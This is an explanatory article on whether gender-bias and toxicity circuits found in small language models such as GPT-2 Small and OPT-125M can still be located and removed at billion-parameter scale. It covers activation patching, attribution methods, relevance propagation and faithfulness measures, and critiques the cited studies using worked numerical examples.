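# Whether a bias or toxicity circuit found in a small language model can still be located at billion-parameter scale

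## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model, and for the result to survive scaling

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. Much of the work is localisation, in which researchers pick one behaviour of a language model, such as writing "she" after a sentence about a nurse, and look for the few parts of the model that produce it. A circuit is a small set of parts that accounts for the behaviour. If the circuit behind a biased or toxic output is small and serves no other purpose, a developer could remove it and leave the rest of the model alone.

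Many of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models in everyday use have billions. In *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) caution that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. It also fails at some tasks that larger models can do. In their tests, GPT-2 Small correctly answered 6% of four-option questions about the colour of an object, while Llama-3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, correctly answered 92%. When a small model can't do a task, it has no working circuit for that task to look for in a larger model. Bias is a better candidate for comparison because small models show it too.

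### The parts that researchers score

GPT-2 and almost all later language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

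Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies forward. In "The nurse said that", a head can bring information about "nurse" forward to "that", where the model has to predict a pronoun. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and adds the result to the running total. A single weight is the smallest part researchers can score or remove.

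An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. Since all outputs are added to the same running total, every component has an edge to every later one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of counting three edges into an attention head, one each for the query, key and value. Counted this way, GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges, the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a paper on circuit-finding methods. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 2.2 million, which is nearly seventy times as many edges for roughly thirteen times the parameters.

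Comparisons between studies depend on which parts of the model each study counts, such as heads or edges. Ten heads are 7% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, and ten edges are 0.03% of its edges, but the smaller percentage does not mean that the edge result is more concentrated.

### Activation patching on one prompt

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. It replaces one internal value with its value from a different input and measures the change in the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a pair of prompts about gender. The clean input, "The nurse said that", brings out the stereotype, and the corrupted input replaces "nurse" with "man".

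| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Logit difference ("she" minus "he") |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | +1.98 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | −2.57 |

The probabilities are theirs. The last column follows from them, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The swap moves the logit difference by 4.55 in total, and patching shows how much of that movement passes through a given component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure that for this pair would run as follows:

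1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the output of one head with its saved value.
3. Measure the logit difference again.
4. Repeat for the next head.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching one head lowers the logit difference from 1.98 to 1.07. The head then accounts for 0.91 of the 4.55, or 20%. If patching does not change the logit difference, either the head's output is the same for both prompts or its outputs differ in a way that does not affect the pronoun.

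Ablation is less specific than patching because it removes everything the head contributes, including whatever has nothing to do with gender. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with an average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching because it isolates the difference between two prompts and tends to keep the model's activations closer to values that occur in normal use.

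A patching result covers only the property that changes between the two prompts, and only prompts of that kind. In the nurse example, the swap replaces a stereotyped word with one that is male by definition. A head with a large effect may therefore carry the stereotype or the ordinary fact that men are called "he", and a developer would want to remove only the stereotype.

### Estimating every edge at once

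Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each part under test. For GPT-2 Small that means 32,491 runs per pair of prompts to cover the edges, and for GPT-2 XL over two million. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtain scores for all edges from two forward passes (one on each input) and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes inside the network. The estimate is:

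effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

The gradient is the rate at which the metric, here the logit difference, changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. Activations are lists of numbers, so the multiplication is done entry by entry and the products are summed.

Suppose a head's output has only two entries, with invented values of 0.8 and −0.2 on the clean input and 0.3 and 0.5 on the corrupted one. The changes are −0.5 and +0.7. If the gradient is 1.2 for the first entry and −0.6 for the second, the estimate is (−0.5 × 1.2) + (0.7 × −0.6) = −1.02. Exact patching of this head, in the example above, gave −0.91. The estimate is about 12% too large because it treats a curved response as a straight line.

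Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same sum to edges, multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The head above might feed the value input of one later head, where the gradient is 1.0 and −0.5, and the query input of another, where it is 0.1 and 0.1. The two edges score −0.85 and +0.02. EAP then ranks all the edges by absolute score and keeps as many from the top as the researcher chooses, so the first edge would probably enter the circuit and the second would not.

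A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong if the metric is flat at the clean input. For example, a neuron might have no effect on the metric until its activation passes 1.2, after which the metric rises one for one with the activation. If the activation is 0.5 on the clean input and 3.0 on the corrupted input, replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one raises the metric by 1.8. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so EAP gives the neuron a score of zero.

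*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this. It keeps the change in activation but averages the gradient over several inputs on a line between the corrupted and the clean one. In the toy case, if the activation changes linearly with the input, five points could have activations of 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at two, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. That is still an estimate, but the neuron no longer drops out of the ranking. Each additional point requires one more pair of passes. Both versions have known errors, which could change with model size.

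### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides up credit for it. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use it to look for the weights behind toxic text, among other things. The rule for passing credit from a neuron j to one of its inputs i is:

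R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance neuron j has received from the layers above it. The term z_ij is what input i contributes to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of those contributions. In a linear layer, z_ij is the input's activation times the connecting weight.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and a relevance of 0.8. One input has activation 2 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 1. The other has activation 1 and weight 3, so it contributes 3. The total is 4, so the inputs receive a quarter and three quarters of the relevance, or 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8. Because relevance is conserved in this way, it is reasonable to describe it as a share of the output.

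The shares need not lie between zero and one. If the second weight were −0.5, the contributions would be 1 and −0.5, the total would be 0.5, and the inputs would receive scores of 1.6 and −0.8. The scores still sum to 0.8, but dividing by a small total has produced two large scores of opposite sign.

Hatefi and colleagues score each component by its average relevance over a set of sample texts. They then delete the lowest-scoring components step by step while the model's performance on the task stays above a threshold, and the components that remain are the circuit. The procedure uses no corrupted input, so the scores cover everything that helped to produce the text, including ordinary grammar. For toxic text, they therefore subtract each component's relevance on general text. A high score means only that the method attributes a large share of the output to a component, and a removal test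 is still needed to establish whether the model needs that component.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only a circuit

Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and leaving the rest of the model intact. They can test whether it is sufficient by keeping the circuit intact and corrupting everything else. The two tests can give different results.

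Suppose two heads both carry the gender of "nurse" forward, and either is enough for the model to write "she". Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate. A circuit with just one of the heads passes the keep-only test, but removing that head has almost no effect because the other still works. In what they call an AND gate, the model needs both heads, so removing one breaks the behaviour, but keeping only that one recovers nothing.

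Real models contain something close to the OR arrangement. Some "backup" heads have little effect until a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda mention an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the lost effect. A developer can therefore remove a circuit that explains the biased output well and still leave most of the bias in place.

Faithfulness puts a number on the keep-only test. Mueller and colleagues define it as:

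faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a value of the metric. In the nurse example, the full model scores 1.98, and the empty circuit, in which every component is corrupted, scores −2.57. If a circuit scores 1.30 (an invented value) when everything outside it is corrupted, its faithfulness is 3.87 / 4.55, or 0.85.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components suppress the behaviour, and a circuit that leaves them out can produce more of it than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that raise performance and for matching what the full model does. They propose a separate measure for each aim. Both measures use faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

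Even a high faithfulness score leaves some room for doubt. Haklay and colleagues distinguish soft faithfulness, which compares the metric in the circuit and in the full model, from hard faithfulness, which checks whether both give the same next token. A circuit could preserve most of the preference for "she" over "he" and still rank a third word highest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* warns that two circuits can share most of their components and still differ a good deal in how well they reproduce the behaviour. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested directly, even when two circuits share many heads.

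Comparing models of different sizes also requires measuring how concentrated the effect is and how many components the circuit contains. Concentration is how small a share of the components carries a stated share of the effect. If 1% of the edges gives a faithfulness of 0.85 in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, concentration is the same, but the circuit has grown from about 325 edges to about 22,000. Whether 22,000 edges count as "a few connections" depends on what the developer plans to do with them.

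Separability is how far a developer can remove the behaviour without harming other abilities. Suppose removing ten heads lowers the logit difference from 1.98 to 0.30, while removing ten random heads lowers it only to 1.80. The ten heads pass the test for localisation, and if removing them raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, only from 30 to 31, the behaviour is also fairly separable. It would not be separable if perplexity rose to 55, because the heads would then matter for much else besides the bias.

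### Three senses of surviving scale

The most literal kind of transfer, copying component numbers from one model to another, does not work. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of a very small model and reports them as heads 1 and 2. If someone retrained the same model from a different random starting point, the researcher would have no reason to expect the same two numbers. The heads in a layer all add their outputs to the same total, so swapping two heads changes only their numbers. The same is true of neurons within an MLP. A larger model may also have a different number of heads per layer.

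Layer numbers do carry meaning, since layers run in a fixed order. A finding about a small model could then survive in a larger one in at least three senses:

- the important components lie at the same relative depth;
- they do the same job by the same algorithm; or
- the method, rerun on the larger model, again yields a small and separable set.

Relative depth is a component's layer number divided by the number of the last layer, counting from zero. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has a relative depth of 9/11, or 0.82, which corresponds to about layer 38 or 39 in GPT-2 XL, where the last layer is 47. Agreement on this measure is fairly weak evidence by itself. If the important heads lie in the middle third of the small model, and could turn up anywhere in the large one, they would land in its middle third by chance one time in three.

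The same kind of component can appear in different layers of different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied "1-back" heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. The study used Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size but share their training data. It covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed in their random start. At all four sizes, the heads appeared after roughly two billion tokens of training. Their position was much less consistent. Even among the 14-million-parameter versions, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some cases and layer 4 in others. Trott looked only at where the heads direct attention and did not remove any, so the study does not establish what they contribute to the output. Its largest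 models are also well below a billion parameters.

A method can succeed in two models and find a different algorithm in each. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Sun and Toneva (2026) report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that earlier studies found one IOI circuit shared by two sizes of GPT-2, and a different one that is consistent across the Pythia sizes. They also note that larger Pythia models need more components for the task, although the algorithm stays the same. Whether the Pythia result changed with scale therefore depends on whether we compare the number of components or the algorithm.

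A circuit might keep its relative depth and algorithm in a larger model but no longer be separable from other behaviour. Imagine that the heads behind the nurse stereotype sit at a relative depth of 0.8 and work the same way in a small and a large model, but in the large model they also connect "she" to a woman named earlier in the text. Removing them would then damage the large model's ability to work out whom "she" refers to in ordinary text.

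These senses are useful for different purposes. If the circuit stays at the same relative depth, a researcher can search a few layers of the large model instead of all of them. If the algorithm stays the same, an explanation from the small model still applies. A developer who only wants to remove the bias needs neither, provided that the search also works on the large model and the components it finds can be removed without damaging other behaviour.

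### When two models have the same circuit

There is no agreed criterion for saying that two models have the same circuit. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits could correspond:

- function, meaning that the components meet the same definition of what they do;
- position, either the same layer or the same relative depth;
- development, meaning that they emerge at a similar point in training;
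- relations, meaning that they connect to other components in a similar way; and
- configuration, meaning that they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

Of the five criteria, Trott regards only function as strictly necessary, while the others add confidence. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, do well on four of the five. They recur across models, form at similar times, sit at similar relative depths and depend on the same kind of partner head. They are a favourable case because continuing a repeated sequence is very close to what language models learn to do. Stereotypes about nurses are a human category, so there is less reason to expect every model to handle them with one dedicated part.

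Sun and Toneva offer a scored test of whether two explanations are equivalent, meaning that every model that fits one also fits the other. They approximate this without writing down either explanation. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for a linear transformation between them. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if the variant and the other model are closer equally often, in which case the two models are indistinguishable on this measure.

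Sun and Toneva first tried the test on a case where they knew the answer. They hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 variants of each. The sorting methods scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the counting methods. On IOI, with models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, and 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. They conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, and that it would be enough to interpret the smaller one.

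That is probably the most direct evidence so far that an algorithm can survive a seventeenfold increase in size, but it does not yet remove the need to search the larger model. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier studies that had identified which components lie outside the IOI circuit in each model. They also offer only a tentative reason why Pythia-160M came out closer to GPT-2 Medium than expected, and Pythia-410M closer to GPT-2 Small. A similar comparison for gender bias or toxicity would first need a tested circuit in both the small model and the large one.

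## Gender bias across the GPT-2 family

The nurse example comes from the first study to trace gender bias through several sizes of one model family. In 2020, Vig and colleagues searched five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled one with 82 million parameters (trained to imitate a larger model) to GPT-2 XL with 1.56 billion. The study is now mainly of historical interest because XL is small by current standards, but later searches for biased components adapted its method.

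### Prompts and the measure of bias

The study used three sets of English prompts. The Professions set inserts 169 professions into 17 templates, which gives 2,873 prompts for the model to continue with "he" or "she". Two examples are "The nurse said that" and "The nurse ran because". Winobias and Winogender contain longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer.

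Vig and colleagues measure bias as a ratio:

y = probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation / probability of the stereotypical one

The model has no preference when y is 1 and favours the stereotype when y is below 1. For "The nurse said that", y is 0.14.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

To find out which components matter, the study used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. In the standard example, a drug for an illness gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In a language model, the drug corresponds to a change in wording and the aspirin to a component.

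For the nurse prompt, the three effects come from three changes:

- total effect: replace "nurse" with "man" and let the whole model respond;
- direct effect: replace "nurse" with "man", but hold the component at its value for "nurse";
- indirect effect: keep "nurse", but give the component its value for "man".

Each effect is the new y divided by the original y, minus 1, averaged over all prompts. With "man" in the sentence, y rises to 13.1, so the total effect for this prompt is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

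The indirect effect measures the result of activation patching on a different scale. Patching the head in the earlier invented example, which accounted for 20% of the full shift in the logit difference, raises y from 0.14 to 0.34. This gives an indirect effect of about 1.5, less than 2% of 92.6. Five such heads could together produce the whole shift, but their separate indirect effects would add up to only 7.4 because y changes exponentially with the logit difference.

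One of the study's main claims is that neurons amplify one another. In GPT-2 Small, patching all neurons at once on the Professions prompts had an effect of 112, while the effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4. Some of that gap, perhaps most of it, could come from the ratio scale. On Winobias, the effects are so small that the scale hardly matters, and there the separate effects of the heads added up to within 12% of their joint effect at every model size.

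### Total effect by model size

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82M | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 131 |
| Small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112 |
| Medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116 |
| Large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 97 |
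| XL | 1,558M | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225 |

The last three columns give total effects. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias effects support this, although they are about the same for Medium and Large. But the Winogender effects stop rising after Large, and the Professions effects show no steady trend, only a jump at XL.

How fast the effect grows with model size depends on the measure. On Winobias, the ratio-based effect is nearly nine times as large in XL as in the distilled model. The study also measured the effect by total variation distance, which here is how much probability moves from one continuation to the other, and it rises only from 0.36 to 0.46. The effect grows by both measures, but calling XL "nine times as biased" would be a poor summary.

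GPT-2 Small with random weights serves as an untrained control, and it shows almost no effect on Professions. On Winobias, however, its effect is 0.07, more than half the distilled model's 0.12, probably because of how the study selected its prompts. For each model, the main results exclude prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest, so even an unbiased model would tend to have a positive average. Without this filter, the Winobias effect falls to 0.01 in the distilled model and 0.66 in XL. The trend with size remains, but the smallest model has very little bias to locate.

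### Where the strongest heads lie

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts from Winobias and Winogender and changed the final word from "she" to "he". They patched only a head's attention weights, which set how much the pronoun draws on each earlier word. If "she" draws more on "nurse" than on "farmer", the model is more likely to continue with "was caring".

In GPT-2 Small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. A greedy search selected these heads by adding, at each step, the one that most increased the joint effect. The first six were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the net effect of all 144.

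The next table compares the different model sizes. The number of heads needed is calculated from the published percentages, and the relative depths are calculated from the three strongest heads that Vig and colleagues name for each model. In "16-5", 16 is the layer and 5 is the head, both counted from zero.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads needed on Winobias | Three strongest heads | Relative depth |
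|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 72 | 6%, about 4 | 3-1, 2-6, 3-6 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Small | 144 | 7%, about 10 | 5-8, 5-10, 4-6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.36 |
| Medium | 384 | 8%, about 31 | 10-12, 10-9, 6-15 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.26 |
| Large | 720 | 6%, about 43 | 16-5, 15-6, 16-19 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.46 |
| XL | 1,200 | no figure published | 16-5, 17-10, 16-24 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.34 |

Concentration barely changes up to GPT-2 Large. The share of heads needed stays between 6% and 8% on Winobias and between 4% and 5% on Winogender, while the number of heads grows about tenfold, in step with model size. A developer who expected ten heads would have to deal with about forty in Large and, if the share held, perhaps seventy or more in XL.

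Vig and colleagues place the strongest heads in the middle layers of every model. This fits Small and Large fairly well, where the named heads sit a little before the midpoint. It fits XL less well, where they sit at the very start of the middle third. At the same relative depth as in Large, XL's heads would be near layer 21. Instead they are in layers 16 and 17, almost the same layer numbers as in Large, although XL has 12 more layers. Relative depth therefore predicts the heads' position well from Small to Large but badly from Large to XL. Three heads per model are too few to tell whether the position really shifts.

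The heads also seem to have similar attention patterns across model sizes. On one Winobias sentence, head 5-10 in GPT-2 Small attends to the stereotypical person, 5-8 to the words just after that person, and 4-6 to the other person. In Large, heads 16-5 and 15-6 attend to the stereotypical person and sometimes the next word, while 16-19 attends to the words after the other person. In XL, 16-5 and 17-10 attend mainly to the word after the stereotypical person, and 16-24 to the word after the other person. The match is approximate, since in Medium all three heads attend to the stereotypical person or the words that follow.

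These patterns look like ordinary pronoun resolution (working out whom "she" refers to), which an earlier study had already linked to head 5-10. If so, removing the heads could damage a skill the model needs. The gender-bias study did not test what else the models lose when the heads are disabled, so its results are evidence of where the bias is located, but not of whether it can be removed without harming other skills. The untrained model with random weights lacks the concentrated pattern, which shows that the pattern comes from training. But training produces heads for pronoun resolution as well as for bias, so this control does not settle whether the two can be separated.

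Other kinds of model gave mixed results. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, showed a similar concentration in a few heads. In BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, the pattern appeared only with some ways of scoring the two continuations. *An Investigation of Structures Responsible for Gender Bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2023) found no particular layer that produces bias and, apart from some rare categories, roughly the same amount of bias in every head. The exceptional heads changed when the researchers fine-tuned the model again. The models and task differ from those in the GPT-2 work, but the result is a reason not to assume that every transformer has its bias concentrated in a few heads.

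### The separate result for neurons

The neuron search gave a different location. Here "neuron" means one entry in the list of numbers that represents a token after a given layer, not a unit inside an MLP as it did earlier. Vig and colleagues patched these entries at the profession word. Across the GPT-2 sizes, the effects were strongest in the word embeddings (the lists the model starts with, counted here as layer 0) and the first layer after them, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that 4% came from layers 0 and 1.

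The effect appears early partly because of how the test works. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man" instead, so layer 0 must be able to carry the full effect. The informative result is that a small fraction of the embedding's entries carries most of that effect.

The concentration did not appear for gender-neutral language. When the study replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 Medium were weaker and spread over all layers. In most of the models outside the GPT-2 family, the effects declined gradually through the layers instead of dropping sharply early on as in GPT-2. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to debiased models and again found the neuron effects in the first two layers, but the top heads were in different layers in different models.

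### Three searches of GPT-2 Small

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, kept to one model and compared three ways of searching it. They looked for the ten most important of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, using an enlarged Professions set of 5,083 prompts. All three methods patch in outputs from a counterfactual sentence ("The man said that"), but they choose the components differently:

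- Causal mediation analysis patches one head at a time and keeps the ten with the largest indirect effects.
- Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) works through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the probability gap between the two pronouns by less than 0.01. The heads in the remaining circuit are the result.
- DiffMask+, a form of differential masking that the study introduced, learns which heads to patch by patching many at once.

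Patching heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, and testing every possible set of ten is not feasible. DiffMask+ turns the choice into a problem that ordinary training can solve. It gives each head a number m between 0 and 1 and replaces the head's output with a mixture:

new output = (1 − m) × normal output + m × counterfactual output

The head is untouched when m is 0 and fully patched when m is 1. If one entry of a head's output is 0.8 normally and 0.3 on the counterfactual sentence, an m of 0.25 gives 0.675. Because the output changes smoothly with m, training can adjust all 144 values of m together. They are adjusted to make the anti-stereotypical pronoun more likely relative to the stereotypical one, while keeping only about ten values above zero and changing the model's predictions as little as possible overall.

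Five of the ten heads appeared in all three lists. This is substantial agreement, since three random lists of ten from 144 would share at least one head only about one time in twenty. Causal mediation analysis and ACDC agreed more closely with each other than with DiffMask+, which had four heads that appeared in neither of the other lists. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the third aim, which only DiffMask+ has, may explain the difference. The agreement shows that the result does not depend much on the search procedure, but it could still depend on the prompts, which were the same in all three searches.

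### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Chintam and colleagues then tested whether the heads were useful for reducing bias. They kept the heads and retrained only selected parts of GPT-2 Small, using about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Each bias score below is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 would mean no consistent preference. CrowS-Pairs is a set of paired sentences that covers gender stereotypes about more than jobs.

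| Retrained part | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |

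The published results for the ACDC heads are identical to those for causal mediation analysis in every column, even though the two lists of heads differ by at least one. This may be a copying error, so it would be unwise to count them as two separate results.

Retraining the DiffMask+ heads improved the CrowS-Pairs score from 0.58 to 0.55, while retraining ten random heads left it unchanged. On Winobias, retraining the random heads worked slightly better than retraining the selected ones. On Professions, the set of prompts used to find the heads, every kind of retraining helped a little, but the model still preferred the stereotype more than 80% of the time.

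Retraining ten heads raised perplexity by about 17%, compared with 44% for retraining the whole model. Chintam and colleagues call the damage minimal, which seems generous given that bias fell by only two or three points. Retraining random heads raised perplexity by as much as retraining the selected ones, so the increase probably comes from the retraining itself and not from any special role of the selected heads. Accuracy on BLiMP, a broad test of grammar, fell from 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.78, although accuracy on subject-verb agreement did not fall.

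### Why the disagreement matters for larger models

All three searches placed most of the important heads in the last four layers of GPT-2 Small, at a relative depth of 0.73 or more. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the study by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, lists the ten strongest heads for the same model, and all ten are in layers 4 to 7, at a relative depth of 0.36 to 0.64.

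Chintam and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the prompts, which do set different tasks. In a Professions prompt, the model has to carry information about "nurse" to the end of the sentence and produce a pronoun. In a Winobias prompt, the pronoun is already there, and the model has to resolve whom it refers to. But one study also patched a head's whole output, while the other patched only its attention weights. Suppose a head attends equally strongly to "nurse" in one sentence and "man" in the other, but copies different information from each. Patching its output would change the prediction, but patching its attention weights would not. So we can't tell from these two studies how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

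Changing the prompts and the intervention moved the location within a single model by more than changing the model size did in the earlier study. There, the average relative depth of the three strongest heads ranged from 0.35 in XL to 0.53 in the distilled model. So if one study found gender bias in the middle of a small model and another found it near the end of a large one, the shift might not be due to size. A fair comparison needs the same prompts, intervention and search method at every size. Vig and colleagues met that condition for pronoun resolution within the GPT-2 family, but their result does not hold for other forms of gender bias, even in GPT-2 Small.

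In GPT-2 XL, which has more than a billion parameters, a few heads still have much larger effects than the rest, and a search designed for smaller models can find them. The XL results don't show how many heads are needed to reproduce the effect, since the published percentages stop at Large, or whether anyone could remove those heads safely. They also come from a single family with one basic design. In many later models, several query heads share the same keys and values, and most models in everyday use have been trained further to follow instructions. *What Changed?* suggests that fine-tuning and debiasing may alter how attention heads behave, so a map of the original model may no longer be accurate after such training. Researchers have since searched GPT-2 and Llama-2 edge by edge for bias, and followed a gendered-pronoun task through the Pythia models. Those studies give a better basis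 for judging what happens beyond GPT-2.

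## Toxic output: a 125-million-parameter result and tests in larger models

Toxic text is harder to trace than a choice between "he" and "she". An insult can take many forms and run over several words, so researchers have no single pair of tokens whose logits they can compare. Most studies instead have the model write a completion and score it with a classifier, a second model that recognises abusive language. Hatefi and colleagues combined such scores with relevance propagation to look for the neurons behind toxic completions in OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of models that Meta released in 2022 and about the same size as GPT-2 Small.

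### Choosing neurons in OPT-125M

The search has five steps:

1. Collect 93 prompts whose completions by OPT-125M score at least 0.9 for toxicity. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text fragments that tend to draw toxic replies, and the scores from Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1.
2. Collect 128 random prompts from C4, a large collection of ordinary web text.
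3. Calculate each neuron's mean relevance on each set.
4. Subtract the toxic mean from the general mean.
5. Remove neurons in order, starting with the lowest result.

Three neurons with invented scores show what the subtraction does.

| Neuron | Mean relevance, general text | Mean relevance, toxic text | General minus toxic | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.07 | First |
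| B | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.03 | Second |
| C | 0.06 | 0.01 | +0.05 | Third |

Neuron B has the highest relevance on toxic text, so ranking on that score alone would put it first for removal. But B also contributes a lot to general text, and the subtraction puts it behind A. This only partly protects B. A neuron that scores 0.00 on general text and 0.03 on toxic text would also come out at −0.03, although removing it would barely affect general text. A researcher who removes every neuron down to −0.03 would remove both. The ranking therefore can't guarantee that the model keeps its general ability, and a separate perplexity test is still necessary.

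### The effect of removing 100 neurons

Hatefi and colleagues report their main result for the first of the two linear layers in each MLP. OPT-125M has 12 such layers with 3,072 neurons each, so the 100 neurons they removed are about 0.3% of the total. Removing them lowered average toxicity without worsening perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. They plot both results but do not give a number for the drop in toxicity.

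Hatefi and colleagues plot changes for individual prompts from the same set of 93 they used to choose the neurons, and they describe no separate test set. The neurons might therefore matter more for the particular words in those prompts than for toxic language in general. Also, a completion that already scores 0.9 or more for toxicity has far more room to become less toxic than more toxic, so almost any disturbance to the model would probably lower the average.

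Removing 100 random neurons would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance alone. Hatefi and colleagues instead compared relevance with two other ways of ranking neurons:

- Wanda, a method for shrinking models, multiplies the absolute size of a weight by the overall size of its input across the sample texts. A weight of −0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2. The score takes no account of what the model goes on to write.
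- The plain gradient, which attribution patching also uses, is often noisy in deep networks.

Both reduced toxicity in some settings, but relevance did so more reliably. This partly answers the objection about disturbance, because it suggests that the choice of neurons matters as well as the number. It does not address the lack of new prompts, since relevance could just be better at picking out neurons that matter for these 93 prompts.

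Hatefi and colleagues recommend removing an intermediate number of neurons, because removing very few hardly changed the model's behaviour and removing many more than 100 damaged its general performance. The figure of 100 neurons, or 0.3%, is a favourable point within that range and not an independent estimate of how many neurons produce toxic text.

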